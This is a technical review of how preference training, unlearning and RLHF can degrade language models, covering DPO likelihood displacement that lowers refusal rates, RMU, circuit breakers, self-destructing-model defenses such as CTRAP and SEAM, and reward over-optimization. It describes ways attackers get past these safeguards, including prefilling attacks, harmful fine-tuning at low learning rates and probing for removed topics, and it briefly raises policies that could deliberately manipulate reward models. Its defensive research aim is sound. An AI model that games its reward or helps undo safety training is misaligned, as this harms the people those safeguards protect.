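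During DPO, the gap in log probability between preferred and rejected answers kept widening, as intended. The log probabilities of the rejected answers fell fastest. Those of the preferred answers sometimes rose at first but then fell as well, though more slowly than those of their paraphrases. Even the random strings, unlike anything in the training data, became much less likely. Ordinary fine-tuning at the same learning rate lowered most of these log probabilities far more slowly.

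Since probabilities must add up to one, other outputs had to become more likely. Ren and Sutherland added up the log probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer. This total rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. In ordinary fine-tuning, the log probability of the preferred answers rose less, from −130 to −90.

This is good evidence that DPO concentrates probability on the tokens that were already most likely. The evidence about repetition is less direct, because those tokens were measured one position at a time along a human-chosen answer, not in text the model wrote. The link to loops is based on the printed samples and earlier findings about peaked predictions.

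If the problem comes from penalizing rejected answers that are already unlikely, making those answers more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this by first fine-tuning Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the preferred and rejected answers, instead of only on the preferred ones. When DPO began, the total probability of the model's favorite tokens dropped sharply, and it ended well below its level under the standard procedure. Other answers also lost probability more slowly.

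Two AI judges compared the resulting models' answers to 1,000 test questions. Before DPO, the model trained on both answers won slightly less than half the time, as expected after training on worse answers. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. After six passes, the figures were 67% and 54%. These comparisons exclude degenerate outputs, so they don't measure whether the model looped less often. Ren reports that degenerate outputs became less common but did not disappear.

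This remedy is risky in safety training because the rejected answer may be instructions for building a weapon. Fine-tuning on that answer before DPO teaches the model what DPO is supposed to discourage, and Ren warns that DPO might not fully undo this. He suggests cutting out the sensitive parts, or training on a variety of acceptable answers so that the model's predictions are flatter when DPO starts. Another option is to have the current model write the answers for each round, but then people or an automated system must judge them during training.

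### When training to refuse lowers refusals

A preferred answer can lose probability even where the squeezing terms cancel. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train models on a single prompt with two one-token answers, so the push toward one answer and the push away from the other acted in the same context. The preferred token's probability still fell by at least 0.21 in every setting. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

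The log probability of preferred answers can fall while the loss improves. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement and trace it to the vectors that a model multiplies by its internal state to get each token's logit. DPO moves that state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's.

Suppose, as an invented example, that answers are two-number vectors, with the preferred answer "No" at (−2, 0), the rejected answer "Never" at (−3, 1) and "Yes" at (2, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (1, −1). A small step in that direction changes the logits in proportion to −2 for "No", −4 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". The loss falls because the gap between "No" and "Never" widens, but only the logit for "Yes" rises. This happens because subtracting two similar answers removes what they share, which here is that both are negative.

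The same thing can happen with refusals. Razin and colleagues had two models write two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal behavior. They labeled refusals as preferred over other answers and used a reward model to choose between two answers of the same type. The models already refused most of the time, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

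These models had written both answers themselves, so using a model's own answers does not prevent displacement, even though it should reduce squeezing. Displacement can also occur without damaging the language, so a test for repetition would miss a model that starts complying with unsafe requests in fluent sentences.

### Remedies and their costs

Razin and colleagues favor removing pairs whose answers are too similar. For each answer, they add up the model's internal states before each token, which gives a vector H for the preferred answer and a vector J for the rejected one. The similarity score is H·J − H·H. In tests on UltraFeedback, groups of pairs with higher scores produced larger falls in the preferred answers' probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other barely predicted these falls.

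Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores, after dividing out the effect of answer length, raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rate dropped again beyond that. Scoring takes only one run of the model over the data, but discarding at least 85% of a dataset is expensive if people wrote or labeled it.

Anchoring keeps all the data and adds a term such as −λ ln p to the loss, where p is the preferred answer's probability and λ sets the strength, so that the model can no longer improve its score by making both answers less likely. Razin and colleagues found that such a term also prevented the drop in refusals, but that filtering raised refusals more. The developer has to choose λ, and the term protects only the preferred answers in the dataset, so other acceptable answers can still lose probability. Too much anchoring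 might make squeezing worse, since Ren and Sutherland found that longer fine-tuning on preferred answers before DPO made other answers lose probability faster once DPO began.

More recent methods weaken the push on the rejected answer instead. CW-DPO, the method of Zhang, Cai and colleagues, multiplies B in the DPO loss by the weight

w = σ((m − f)/t)

where m is the rejected answer's average log probability per token, f is a chosen floor and t controls how sharply the weight changes. With f at −3 and t at 0.5, an answer averaging −2 has a weight of 0.88 and one averaging −5 has a weight of 0.02. Training mostly stops pushing on answers that the model was unlikely to give anyway.

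They tested it on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that handles both images and text. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, it scored 74.6, compared with 71.1 for DPO and 71.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. It also wrote better image captions than either. These tests didn't measure looping or safety.

CW-DPO also requires an extra training stage and four more settings. That stage is meant to stop the model from making rejected answers unlikely too early, but the printed formula penalizes the model when those answers become too likely, which should have the opposite effect. The stage did keep entropy higher than ordinary fine-tuning did. Still, the weight w is the better-supported part of the method, and it accounted for most of the improvement in separate tests.

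*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) proposes MaPPO, which multiplies B by the difference between the two answers' quality scores. A reward model assigns these scores on a scale with a range of 1. In one example, both answers correctly work out how long a printer needs to print 200 pages, and they score 0.95 and 0.91. DPO treats the second answer as simply wrong, while MaPPO gives it a weight of 0.04, the difference between the two scores.

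| Model | Log probability of preferred answer | Log probability of rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −14.3 | −43.4 |
| After DPO | −121.5 | −443.2 |
| After MaPPO | −10.4 | −321.1 |

MaPPO kept the preferred answer likely, but the probability of the other correct answer still fell by most of the amount it fell under DPO. Keeping the preferred answer likely is evidently easier than keeping the alternatives likely, and without likely alternatives a model puts too much probability on a single next word.

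MaPPO seems to limit wider damage. DPO lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 81.7 to 71.3, while MaPPO lowered it only to 80.1. On Arena-Hard, which compares answers to difficult technical questions with those of an older GPT-4 model, training with MaPPO gave a score of 59.2, compared with 45.5 for DPO. MaPPO adds no settings to tune, but it needs a quality score for every answer, which brings back the reward model that DPO was designed to avoid.

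MaPPO and CW-DPO would behave very differently on safety data. A polite refusal and a set of bomb-making instructions should differ greatly in quality, so MaPPO would give the instructions a weight near 1 and act almost like DPO. CW-DPO would reduce the penalty if the model was already very unlikely to write the instructions, which is when squeezing is worst. If both answers were similar refusals, MaPPO would reduce the penalty, while CW-DPO would leave it nearly intact because the model is likely to write either one. Combining the two weights might cover both cases, but neither Lan nor Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested that.

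## Safeguards that make a model break down on purpose

Some safeguards deliberately make a model produce nonsense, so that someone who asks for help with a biological weapon learns nothing from the answer. Gradient ascent and preference training also produce nonsense, but as a side effect. The engineering problem with deliberate breakdown is confining it to hazardous requests or to copies of the model that someone has retrained for harm.

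### Scrambling activations with RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU along with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, hacking and chemistry. According to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), RMU is still one of the most widely used unlearning methods.

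Before training, RMU draws a random direction u, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, and keeps it fixed from then on. Training changes the model so that hazardous text produces activations close to c·u at one chosen layer, where c is a large constant. Let a(t) be the activation for token t in the model being trained and a₀(t) the activation in the reference model. The two terms are

forget loss = average of ‖a(t) − c·u‖² over tokens of hazardous text

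retain loss = average of ‖a(t) − a₀(t)‖² over tokens of harmless text

where ‖·‖² is the squared distance. Training minimizes the forget loss plus α times the retain loss.

In an invented example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 20, so the target is (12, 16). A hazardous token with the activation (1, −2) has a forget loss of 11² + 18², or 445. If a harmless token's activation drifts from (2, 1) to (2.5, 1), its retain loss is only 0.25, but with α at 100 it adds 25 to the total. A large α keeps small amounts of damage elsewhere from being negligible next to the forget loss.

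Every hazardous token has the same target, so the activations at that layer lose most of the information about the text's content. They are also unusually large, and Li and colleagues found that this makes them hard for later layers to process. The forget loss can't fall below zero, so RMU has an end point that gradient ascent lacks, but it needs a suitable c. Adaptive RMU, a variant described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), sets c according to the size of the reference model's activations on the same text.

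On the biology questions in WMDP, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. On the hacking questions, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 28.2%. The model's MMLU score fell only from 58.1 to 57.1, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of written conversation, fell from 7.33 to 7.10. Another method, based on gradient ascent, left biology accuracy at 59.5% and reduced the MT-Bench score to 1.00, the lowest possible score.

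Li and colleagues also attacked a larger model, Yi-34B, with a program that searches for text to make a model comply. On one biology prompt and one hacking prompt, the original model complied within 50 search steps, while the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500. This is weak evidence because it covers only two prompts. RMU changes only three layers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

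### Harmless questions in the same field

RMU also damages harmless knowledge closely related to the hazardous subject. After RMU, Zephyr-7B kept its scores in college biology and college computer science but lost much accuracy in virology and computer security, even though the MMLU questions on those two subjects are introductory. This loss is hard to see in the overall MMLU average because it covers so many other subjects.

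Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia articles as the retain set because RMU worked better when the retain and forget sets were clearly different. They had also collected harmless virology texts, which would be the obvious remedy, but training on texts close to the hazardous material tended to restore the knowledge that the forget term was removing.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords. Once the model detects a hazardous concept, it distorts the activations for every later token in the prompt. The model could therefore fail to answer a nurse's question about vaccination because of one virus name near the beginning.

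Newer variants are designed to break less of the model. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) moves activations mainly along the dimensions that matter most for the forget set. PINT, the method in *Forget What Comes Next*, removes only the part of the activations that helps predict the next token, instead of pushing all hazardous text to one point. Developers could also control access. Li and colleagues suggest giving the original model to vetted virologists and security professionals and the unlearned one to everyone else.

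### Circuit breakers

RMU responds to hazardous subjects. Circuit breakers respond to the process of writing a harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that refusal training leaves this process intact, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still use it. Their main technique, representation rerouting, trains small adapters so that the activations for harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. If r is the new activation and r₀ the original, the terms are

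rerouting loss = max(0, cos(r, r₀)) on harmful text

retain loss = ‖r − r₀‖ on harmless text

The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If r₀ is (3, 4), an r of (4, −3) gives a loss of zero, and turning it further doesn't lower the loss. During training, the weight of the rerouting loss falls steadily while that of the retain loss rises from zero, until the two are equal at the last step. Zou and colleagues also tried random targets like RMU's, but found that the right-angle loss balanced safety and ability better. The right-angle loss also needs no constant c.

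A model that refuses harmful requests rarely produces the activations that the method is meant to break. Zou and colleagues solved this by deleting the requests from the harmful training examples and keeping the answers. They filled the retain set with ordinary conversations and XSTest prompts. This should reduce false alarms, but XSTest can no longer serve as an independent check for them on these models.

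The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with, averaged over nine kinds of attack and plain requests. The last column is an average over general benchmarks.

| Model | Harmful compliance | MT-Bench | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 76.7% | 7.60 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B, adversarial training | 31.7% | 6.00 | 61.2 |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 | 65.4 |
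| Llama-3-8B, original | 38.1% | 8.05 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 | 68.3 |

The clearest result comes from prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and the model continues it. These attacks succeeded 84.9% of the time on the original Llama model and 3.3% on the version with circuit breakers. Refusal training mostly affects how an answer begins, whereas circuit breakers can interrupt a harmful answer that is already under way.

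### Partial model collapse

*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) uses model collapse, the decline caused by training on generated text, to erase chosen answers. In each round of the method, called partial model collapse, the model writes several answers to a forget-set question. Each answer gets a reward r, which is 1 minus its word overlap with the answer the model gave before unlearning. The method draws one answer with probability proportional to e^(r/τ), where τ is a temperature, and trains the model on it. Ordinary training on the retain set continues at the same time.

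Suppose τ is 0.25 and three answers have rewards of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. Their chances of selection are about 3%, 12% and 85%. Training on the chosen answer makes similar ones more likely, so the next round starts further from the original model. Scholten and colleagues prove that the reward converges to its maximum if the model can already produce an answer with that reward and training has no approximation errors.

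No training step directly lowers the probability of the correct answer, which avoids the squeezing effect. But the reward measures only difference from the old answer, so a string of random words can score as highly as a polite refusal. The trained models produced invented facts, gibberish or generic replies such as "There is no public information". Scholten and colleagues leave designing rewards that penalize invented facts and gibberish to future work.

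Scholten and colleagues tested the method on the 10% TOFU task with three models of up to 12 billion parameters, trying 100 combinations of settings for each method they compared. It gave a better trade-off between forgetting and general performance than gradient ascent, NPO and the other methods. General performance dropped considerably when the old answers collapsed, then quickly recovered. A developer who saw only a checkpoint from that point might abandon a run that was about to succeed. The method takes somewhat more computing time, and they did not test whether further training brings the old answers back.

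Partial model collapse needs a known list of questions. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a problem that has no such list. Coding models recommend software packages that don't exist, and criminals can register those names and fill the packages with malicious code. The paper's system keeps rewording prompts to find new invented names. It then applies the NPO loss only to the tokens of those names, reinforces real package names, and keeps the surrounding code close to the base model's output. Invented packages became 88% less common on new prompts, and scores on coding benchmarks held up. This is an unusually narrow form of confinement, but it depends on a register of real package names, and no equivalent exists for dangerous advice.

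### Models that fail when someone retrains them

Anyone with a model's weights can train it further, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. In *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), two unlearning defenses, one of them NPO, slowed harmful training of Llama-2-7B at first, but their protection was largely gone after about 400 steps. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the model's general ability to learn, which selective unlearning leaves intact. They propose instead a model that loses this ability when someone trains it for harm.

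The idea of a self-destructing model dates from 2022. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, tested it on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. They replaced all pronouns in a set of biographies with "they" and tried to make the model good at identifying a person's profession but useless for identifying gender. Their algorithm repeatedly simulates an attacker who trains the model on gender for several steps. It then adjusts the starting weights so that this training leaves the model bad at identifying gender, while keeping the loss on professions low.

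Real attackers could then try 50 combinations of training settings, but their models classified gender no better than models trained from random weights. The defended model still classified professions well. Without the simulated training steps, the defense had no visible effect. The experiment covered one pair of classification tasks and did not test text generation.

#### CTRAP's simulated step

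CTRAP, short for collapse trap, applies the idea to chat models by training them to fall into a repetition loop after a harmful update. Let w be the model's weights and C(w) the average of −ln p("error") at each position in ordinary dialogue. C is low when the model answers everything with "error". If A(w) is the usual alignment loss and g is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, training minimizes

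A(w) + λ C(w − αg)

The weights w − αg are those the model would have after one step of harmful training. The formula applies C only to these weights, so the released model can behave normally even though one such step would make it collapse. Legitimate training should move the weights in other directions and not trigger the collapse.

Yi and colleagues trained three models on 100 to 500 harmful examples, or on movie-review data that was 5% to 25% harmful. The table shows the average percentage of answers a moderation model classed as harmful when the models were given new harmful prompts. The last column instead gives accuracy on GSM8K after harmless training on school mathematics. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary alignment and the second is for CTRAP.

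| Model | Harmful data only | Mixed data | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 39.4 / 5.2 | 16.2 / 2.1 | 50.7 / 53.8 |
| Llama2-7B | 34.2 / 10.4 | 22.7 / 3.6 | 10.9 / 10.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 22.4 / 1.5 | 15.4 / 1.3 | 60.5 / 57.5 |

The protection weakened with more harmful data. On Gemma2-9B, the harm score rose from 2.5% after 300 harmful examples to 11.3% after 500. The protection also depends on α, the size of the simulated step. In a separate test, halving α raised the harm score from 2.2% to 8.4%.

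It is less clear that the models collapsed. Yi and colleagues print one answer that begins "There are no" and then repeats "error" to the end, but they report no score for general ability after harmful training in their main tables. They also report that the collapse loss rises when the trap activates, although by their formula it should fall.

#### SEAM's opposed gradients

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) links harmful learning to general damage more directly. Its method, SEAM, computes one gradient on harmful answers and another on harmless ones, and adds the cosine between them to the training loss. Minimizing the cosine turns the gradients in opposite directions, so a step that lowers the loss on harmful answers raises the loss on harmless ones.

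For example, suppose the gradient of the harmful loss is (1, 0) and the gradient of the harmless loss is (−0.6, 0.8). An attack step of size 0.1 along (−1, 0) lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the harmless loss by about 0.06. SEAM also trains refusals and uses a dampened form of gradient ascent on harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model while taking them.

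In one test on Llama2-7B, Wang and colleagues built the trap from seven categories of harmful content and attacked the model with data from the other categories. They measured general ability as the average score on four multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Attacker's learning rate | Harm, undefended | Ability, undefended | Harm, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
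| 0.00002 | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 0.00005 | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 0.00008 | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 0.0001 | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 0.0002 | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At the highest learning rate, the model is close to guessing. This is better evidence of self-destruction than Yi and colleagues offer, because general ability falls as the attack gets stronger. The weakest attack, at a learning rate of 0.00002, worked best. It met Wang and colleagues' standard for a compromised model, which is a harm score above 10 and general ability above 30. An attacker might therefore do better with a low learning rate than a high one.

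When harmful examples made up 20% of otherwise ordinary training data, the model with SEAM resisted the attack without collapsing. Its harm score was 9.5, compared with 76.6 without SEAM, and its general ability stayed at 50.8.

### Longer attacks and legitimate training

One strong argument for making a model self-destruct is that an attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defense succeeds if it prevents either. But the defense has to keep working for as long as the attacker keeps training.

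In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested this by training defended models on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes. They tested six defenses, including CTRAP but not SEAM, on four models at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful after this training than at release. With CTRAP on Zephyr-7B at the highest learning rate, harm rose from 0.028 to 0.521 on a scale from 0 to 1, while general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. The harm score measures how useful an answer is to the person asking, so a model that only repeated "error" could not have reached 0.521, which shows that the trap did not disable the model.

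*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) likewise found that earlier defenses failed under ordinary fine-tuning once the learning rate varied. Its method, SpecDef, made training diverge at every learning rate tested when SpecDef's strength setting was high enough. The paper counts a collapsed model as a success for the defender.

If harmless training set off the trap, a customer would pay for a broken model. The evidence so far is reassuring but limited. Averaged over three models, CTRAP kept accuracy on sentiment, news and mathematics tasks within a point of ordinary alignment, although Qwen2-7B lost three points in mathematics. Wang and colleagues ran a more relevant test, training a SEAM model on 2,000 sensitive but harmless prompts. Its general ability score rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and it wrongly refused 8% of safe XSTest prompts, down from 16%.

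However, that training used low-rank adapters, which Wang and colleagues class among the weaker forms of attack that may not destroy a SEAM model even when the data are harmful. A hospital that retrained every weight on toxicology records at a high learning rate would be a harder case. *Antibody* (2026) avoids some of this risk by training the model to refuse after a simulated harmful step, whereas CTRAP trains it to collapse. A false alarm would then be more likely to cause unwanted refusals than to ruin the model.

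### What a breakdown gives away

Suppressing an answer too strongly can reveal it. Scholten and colleagues turned 84 forget-set questions from TOFU into multiple-choice questions and always picked the option to which the unlearned model assigned the lowest probability. They had reworded the answers, but after NPO this method still often found the correct one when one option had an extremely low probability. It did not do so after partial model collapse.

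RMU seems less exposed to this trick, since its WMDP scores stayed slightly above chance. But its gibberish shows which subjects the developer removed, and someone could map their boundaries by asking many questions and noting where the text breaks down. Refusals give the same information. This hardly matters for biological weapons, because people already expect developers to restrict that subject. It matters more when a person has asked a company to delete private facts, because if the model produces gibberish only about that person, users can infer that there was something to delete.

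## How RLHF ends in nonsense and what restrains it

RLHF trains a language model toward whatever text scores highest, and sometimes that text is nonsense. DPO works from a fixed set of answer pairs, but in RLHF the model keeps writing new answers, so it can produce high-scoring text unlike anything people judged when they gave feedback.

### The training loop

The reward model learns to predict people's choices between answers and gives each answer a score. The policy is the language model in training. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer an answer with score r to one with score s is e^r/(e^r + e^s), so there is a 73% chance that people prefer the answer that scores 1 point higher.

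The policy then answers new prompts over many rounds and learns from the reward model's scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to GPT-2. The simplest tasks needed only 5,000 human comparisons, but the policy wrote 2 million pieces of text for the reward model to score, so no human had read most of the text that shaped the policy.

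Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used way to carry out the update. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as a simplified form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method that Ziegler and colleagues used. PPO needs an extra network to estimate what score to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

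A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 have advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Let q be an answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. (Most implementations compute q for each token.) Training maximizes the average of

min(qA, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip holds q between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, the update gains nothing from making a good answer more than 20% likelier, or a bad one more than 20% less likely, before the policy writes a new batch. Below-average answers get a downward push, like the rejected answers in DPO. The policy wrote them recently, though, so they are rarely very unlikely, and the squeezing effect should be milder.

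### Why the best-scoring text takes everything

This loop doesn't require the policy to keep writing like a language model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if training succeeds completely, the policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring text, or to several texts that tie for first place. Expected reward is an average, so it is highest when the policy produces only top-scoring texts. This holds even if the reward model matches human preferences perfectly, because expected reward takes no account of variety.

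Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue passages from books in a positive tone, using a classifier of Amazon reviews as the reward and leaving out any restraint. The policy gave passages about a romance, a quarrel and a plane explosion the same continuation, which began "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated the policy's output 99.97% positive on average. When they added a bonus for high entropy, the policy wrote more varied nonsense with the same average score. Keeping entropy high evidently does not keep the text coherent.

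The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The policy then maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible policy under this objective is

p(x) = p₀(x) × exp(reward(x)/β) / Z

Here p₀(x) is the probability of text x under the reference model, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training now reweights the reference model's whole distribution instead of searching for the single highest-reward text. Two texts with equal rewards keep the same probability ratio they had under the reference model.

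In this invented example, the reward model makes a mistake and gives a string of nonsense the highest score:

| Text | Reward | Reference probability | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answer | 1.0 | 60% | 64% | 16% |
| Adequate answer | 0.8 | 39.9% | 35% | 5% |
| Nonsense | 3.0 | 0.1% | 1% | 79% |

The mistake determines the outcome under the weaker penalty but hardly matters under the stronger one. A reference model assigns real nonsense a probability far below one in a thousand, so even a fairly weak penalty can prevent it.

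Chen and Wang found that even an undamaged model gives the next copy of a repeated phrase a probability close to 1. The KL penalty at each token depends on the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, so once both are near 1, continuing the loop adds almost no penalty. A KL penalty should therefore guard against word salad much better than against long repetition loops. This is an inference from the formula and those measurements, and it would explain why some developers penalize repetition separately.

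### How true reward rises and then falls

A policy usually improves for a while before it gets worse. Measuring this is expensive because people have to judge answers from many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then trained a GPT-3 policy against the smaller models. They treated the large model's score as the true reward and could check it as often as they liked.

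The learned reward kept rising while the true reward rose and then fell, which is reward over-optimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

The constant a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly errors in the reward model reduce it later. The true reward peaks when ln d = a/b − 1. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.4, it peaks at d = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20, where it is 1.79 above the starting policy's reward. At a KL divergence of about 148, it falls back to the starting policy's level, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was before training.

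Larger reward models had a smaller b, while a stayed about the same. In the illustration, lowering b to 0.3 moves the peak to a KL divergence of about 106 and raises its height to 3.09. More comparison data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. Policy size mattered little. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

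The formula describes a decline in quality, which may begin long before the text breaks down. Its constants must be measured for each system, so a KL divergence of 20 is not a general safety limit. Gao and colleagues caution against comparing methods by KL divergence, because choosing the best of many samples achieves the same gain with much less divergence than reinforcement learning. A small, targeted change to a policy can also greatly alter its behavior.

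*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the result to DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. It fitted the same formula, using GPT-4's judgments of the answers in place of the true reward, and the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, a likely cause because reward models often favor long answers, did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

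At least in mathematics and programming, many developers have also replaced the reward model with a program that checks the final answer or runs the code. That removes many scoring errors, but a policy can still write pages of repetition before a correct answer and receive the full reward. Gao and colleagues warned that their curve might not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model. Their own policies were too weak to do that, but today's models are much more capable.

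### Exploited errors, lost variety and missing signal

Over-optimization begins with mistakes in the reward model, and *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how extreme those mistakes can be. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the first is truly better than each of the others by 1 point. People compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. There is a 27% chance that this single comparison favors the third answer. If it does, the reward model can always lower its loss by widening the third answer's lead over the first, so with enough training the lead grows without limit.

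A policy trained on these scores would settle on the third answer. The KL penalty can't prevent this if the reward model trains to convergence, because the reward grows without limit, and so does exp(reward/β). Real answers resemble the third one more than the second, since people compare most of them at most once. Zhu and colleagues propose replacing each hard label, "A beat B", with a softer one that moves toward the reward model's prediction after every pass through the data, so that rare comparisons have little effect. In practice, developers have often stopped training the reward model after a single pass.

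Entropy collapse can happen when every score is correct. The policy concentrates its probability on a few answers, and alternatives of equal quality disappear. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the way an answer's current probability multiplies its own update. In a simple model with one logit per answer, the push on each logit is

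probability × (reward − average reward)

Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two are right (reward 1) while the third is wrong (reward 0). The average reward is 0.8. Training pushes each answer up or down by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which gives +0.10, +0.06 and −0.16. The first answer pulls further ahead of the second, although they are equally good. In the next round its lead is larger, so its push is also larger relative to the second answer's.

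Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, which seems too strong. The drift depends on some answers scoring worse than others, and it slows as the worse answers become rare. A KL penalty also changes the end point, since the solution Korbak and colleagues derived keeps answers with equal scores in their original ratio. Sinha and colleagues reply that the penalty only opposes the pressure toward collapse and needs careful tuning. That is fair, because a developer who weakens the penalty to gain reward also weakens the protection.

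Their remedy divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. A correct solution that appears in 8 of 16 samples earns 2, and one that appears in 4 earns 4. On a small grid with four equally good destinations, ordinary GRPO settled on one of them, while the modified version found all four. The modified version's distance from the ideal distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for ordinary GRPO. In a four-dimensional version of the task, the modification reduced the distance by less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

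This method seems hard to apply to safety training. Two chat answers are almost never identical, so someone would have to decide which ones count as the same outcome. The method is also meant to make each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, so an evasive answer with a reward of 0.5 would still appear half as often as a good one with a reward of 1.

GRPO training can also stall when all the answers to a prompt get the same score, such as all 0 or all 1, because every advantage is then zero and the reward produces no update. Entropy collapse makes this more common by making the answers alike. In the extreme case, the policy gives one stock reply to everything, so its samples earn identical scores and the reward can't move it away from that reply. If the developers included a KL term, that term still pulls the policy toward the reference model.

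GRPO magnifies small reward differences when the rewards in a group are nearly tied. Because it divides by the group's standard deviation, a group with half its rewards at 0.700 and half at 0.701 gets the same advantages, +1 and −1, as a group split evenly between right and wrong answers. When a reward model's scores are this close, much of the difference between them may be noise.

Developers can avoid many uninformative groups by adjusting the prompts. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Zyphra did this in one stage of training its reasoning model, ZAYA1-8B. The 400 kinds of puzzle used in that stage start at a difficulty where the model solves about half. They get harder when the model solves more than 70% of a group and easier when it solves none. Safety prompts have no such difficulty setting, and a model that already refuses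 a harmful request in every sample learns nothing more from that request.

### A harmful model that stayed fluent

Ziegler and colleagues also showed by accident that a KL penalty has little to do with safety. While reorganizing their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, because the training signal includes the KL penalty, and reversing the whole signal would have rewarded the policy for moving away from natural language. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself. The two reversals evidently canceled for the penalty, leaving only the human preferences reversed.

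Training therefore pushed the policy toward the worst-rated text that still read like English. Raters were instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The raters kept scoring this output while the researchers slept, and nobody noticed the problem until training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues later suggested letting any rater halt a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can.

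This model would have passed a check for repetition or gibberish. The penalty preserved the reference model's language, as intended, and the reward determined what the policy used it for.

### Evidence for the restraints

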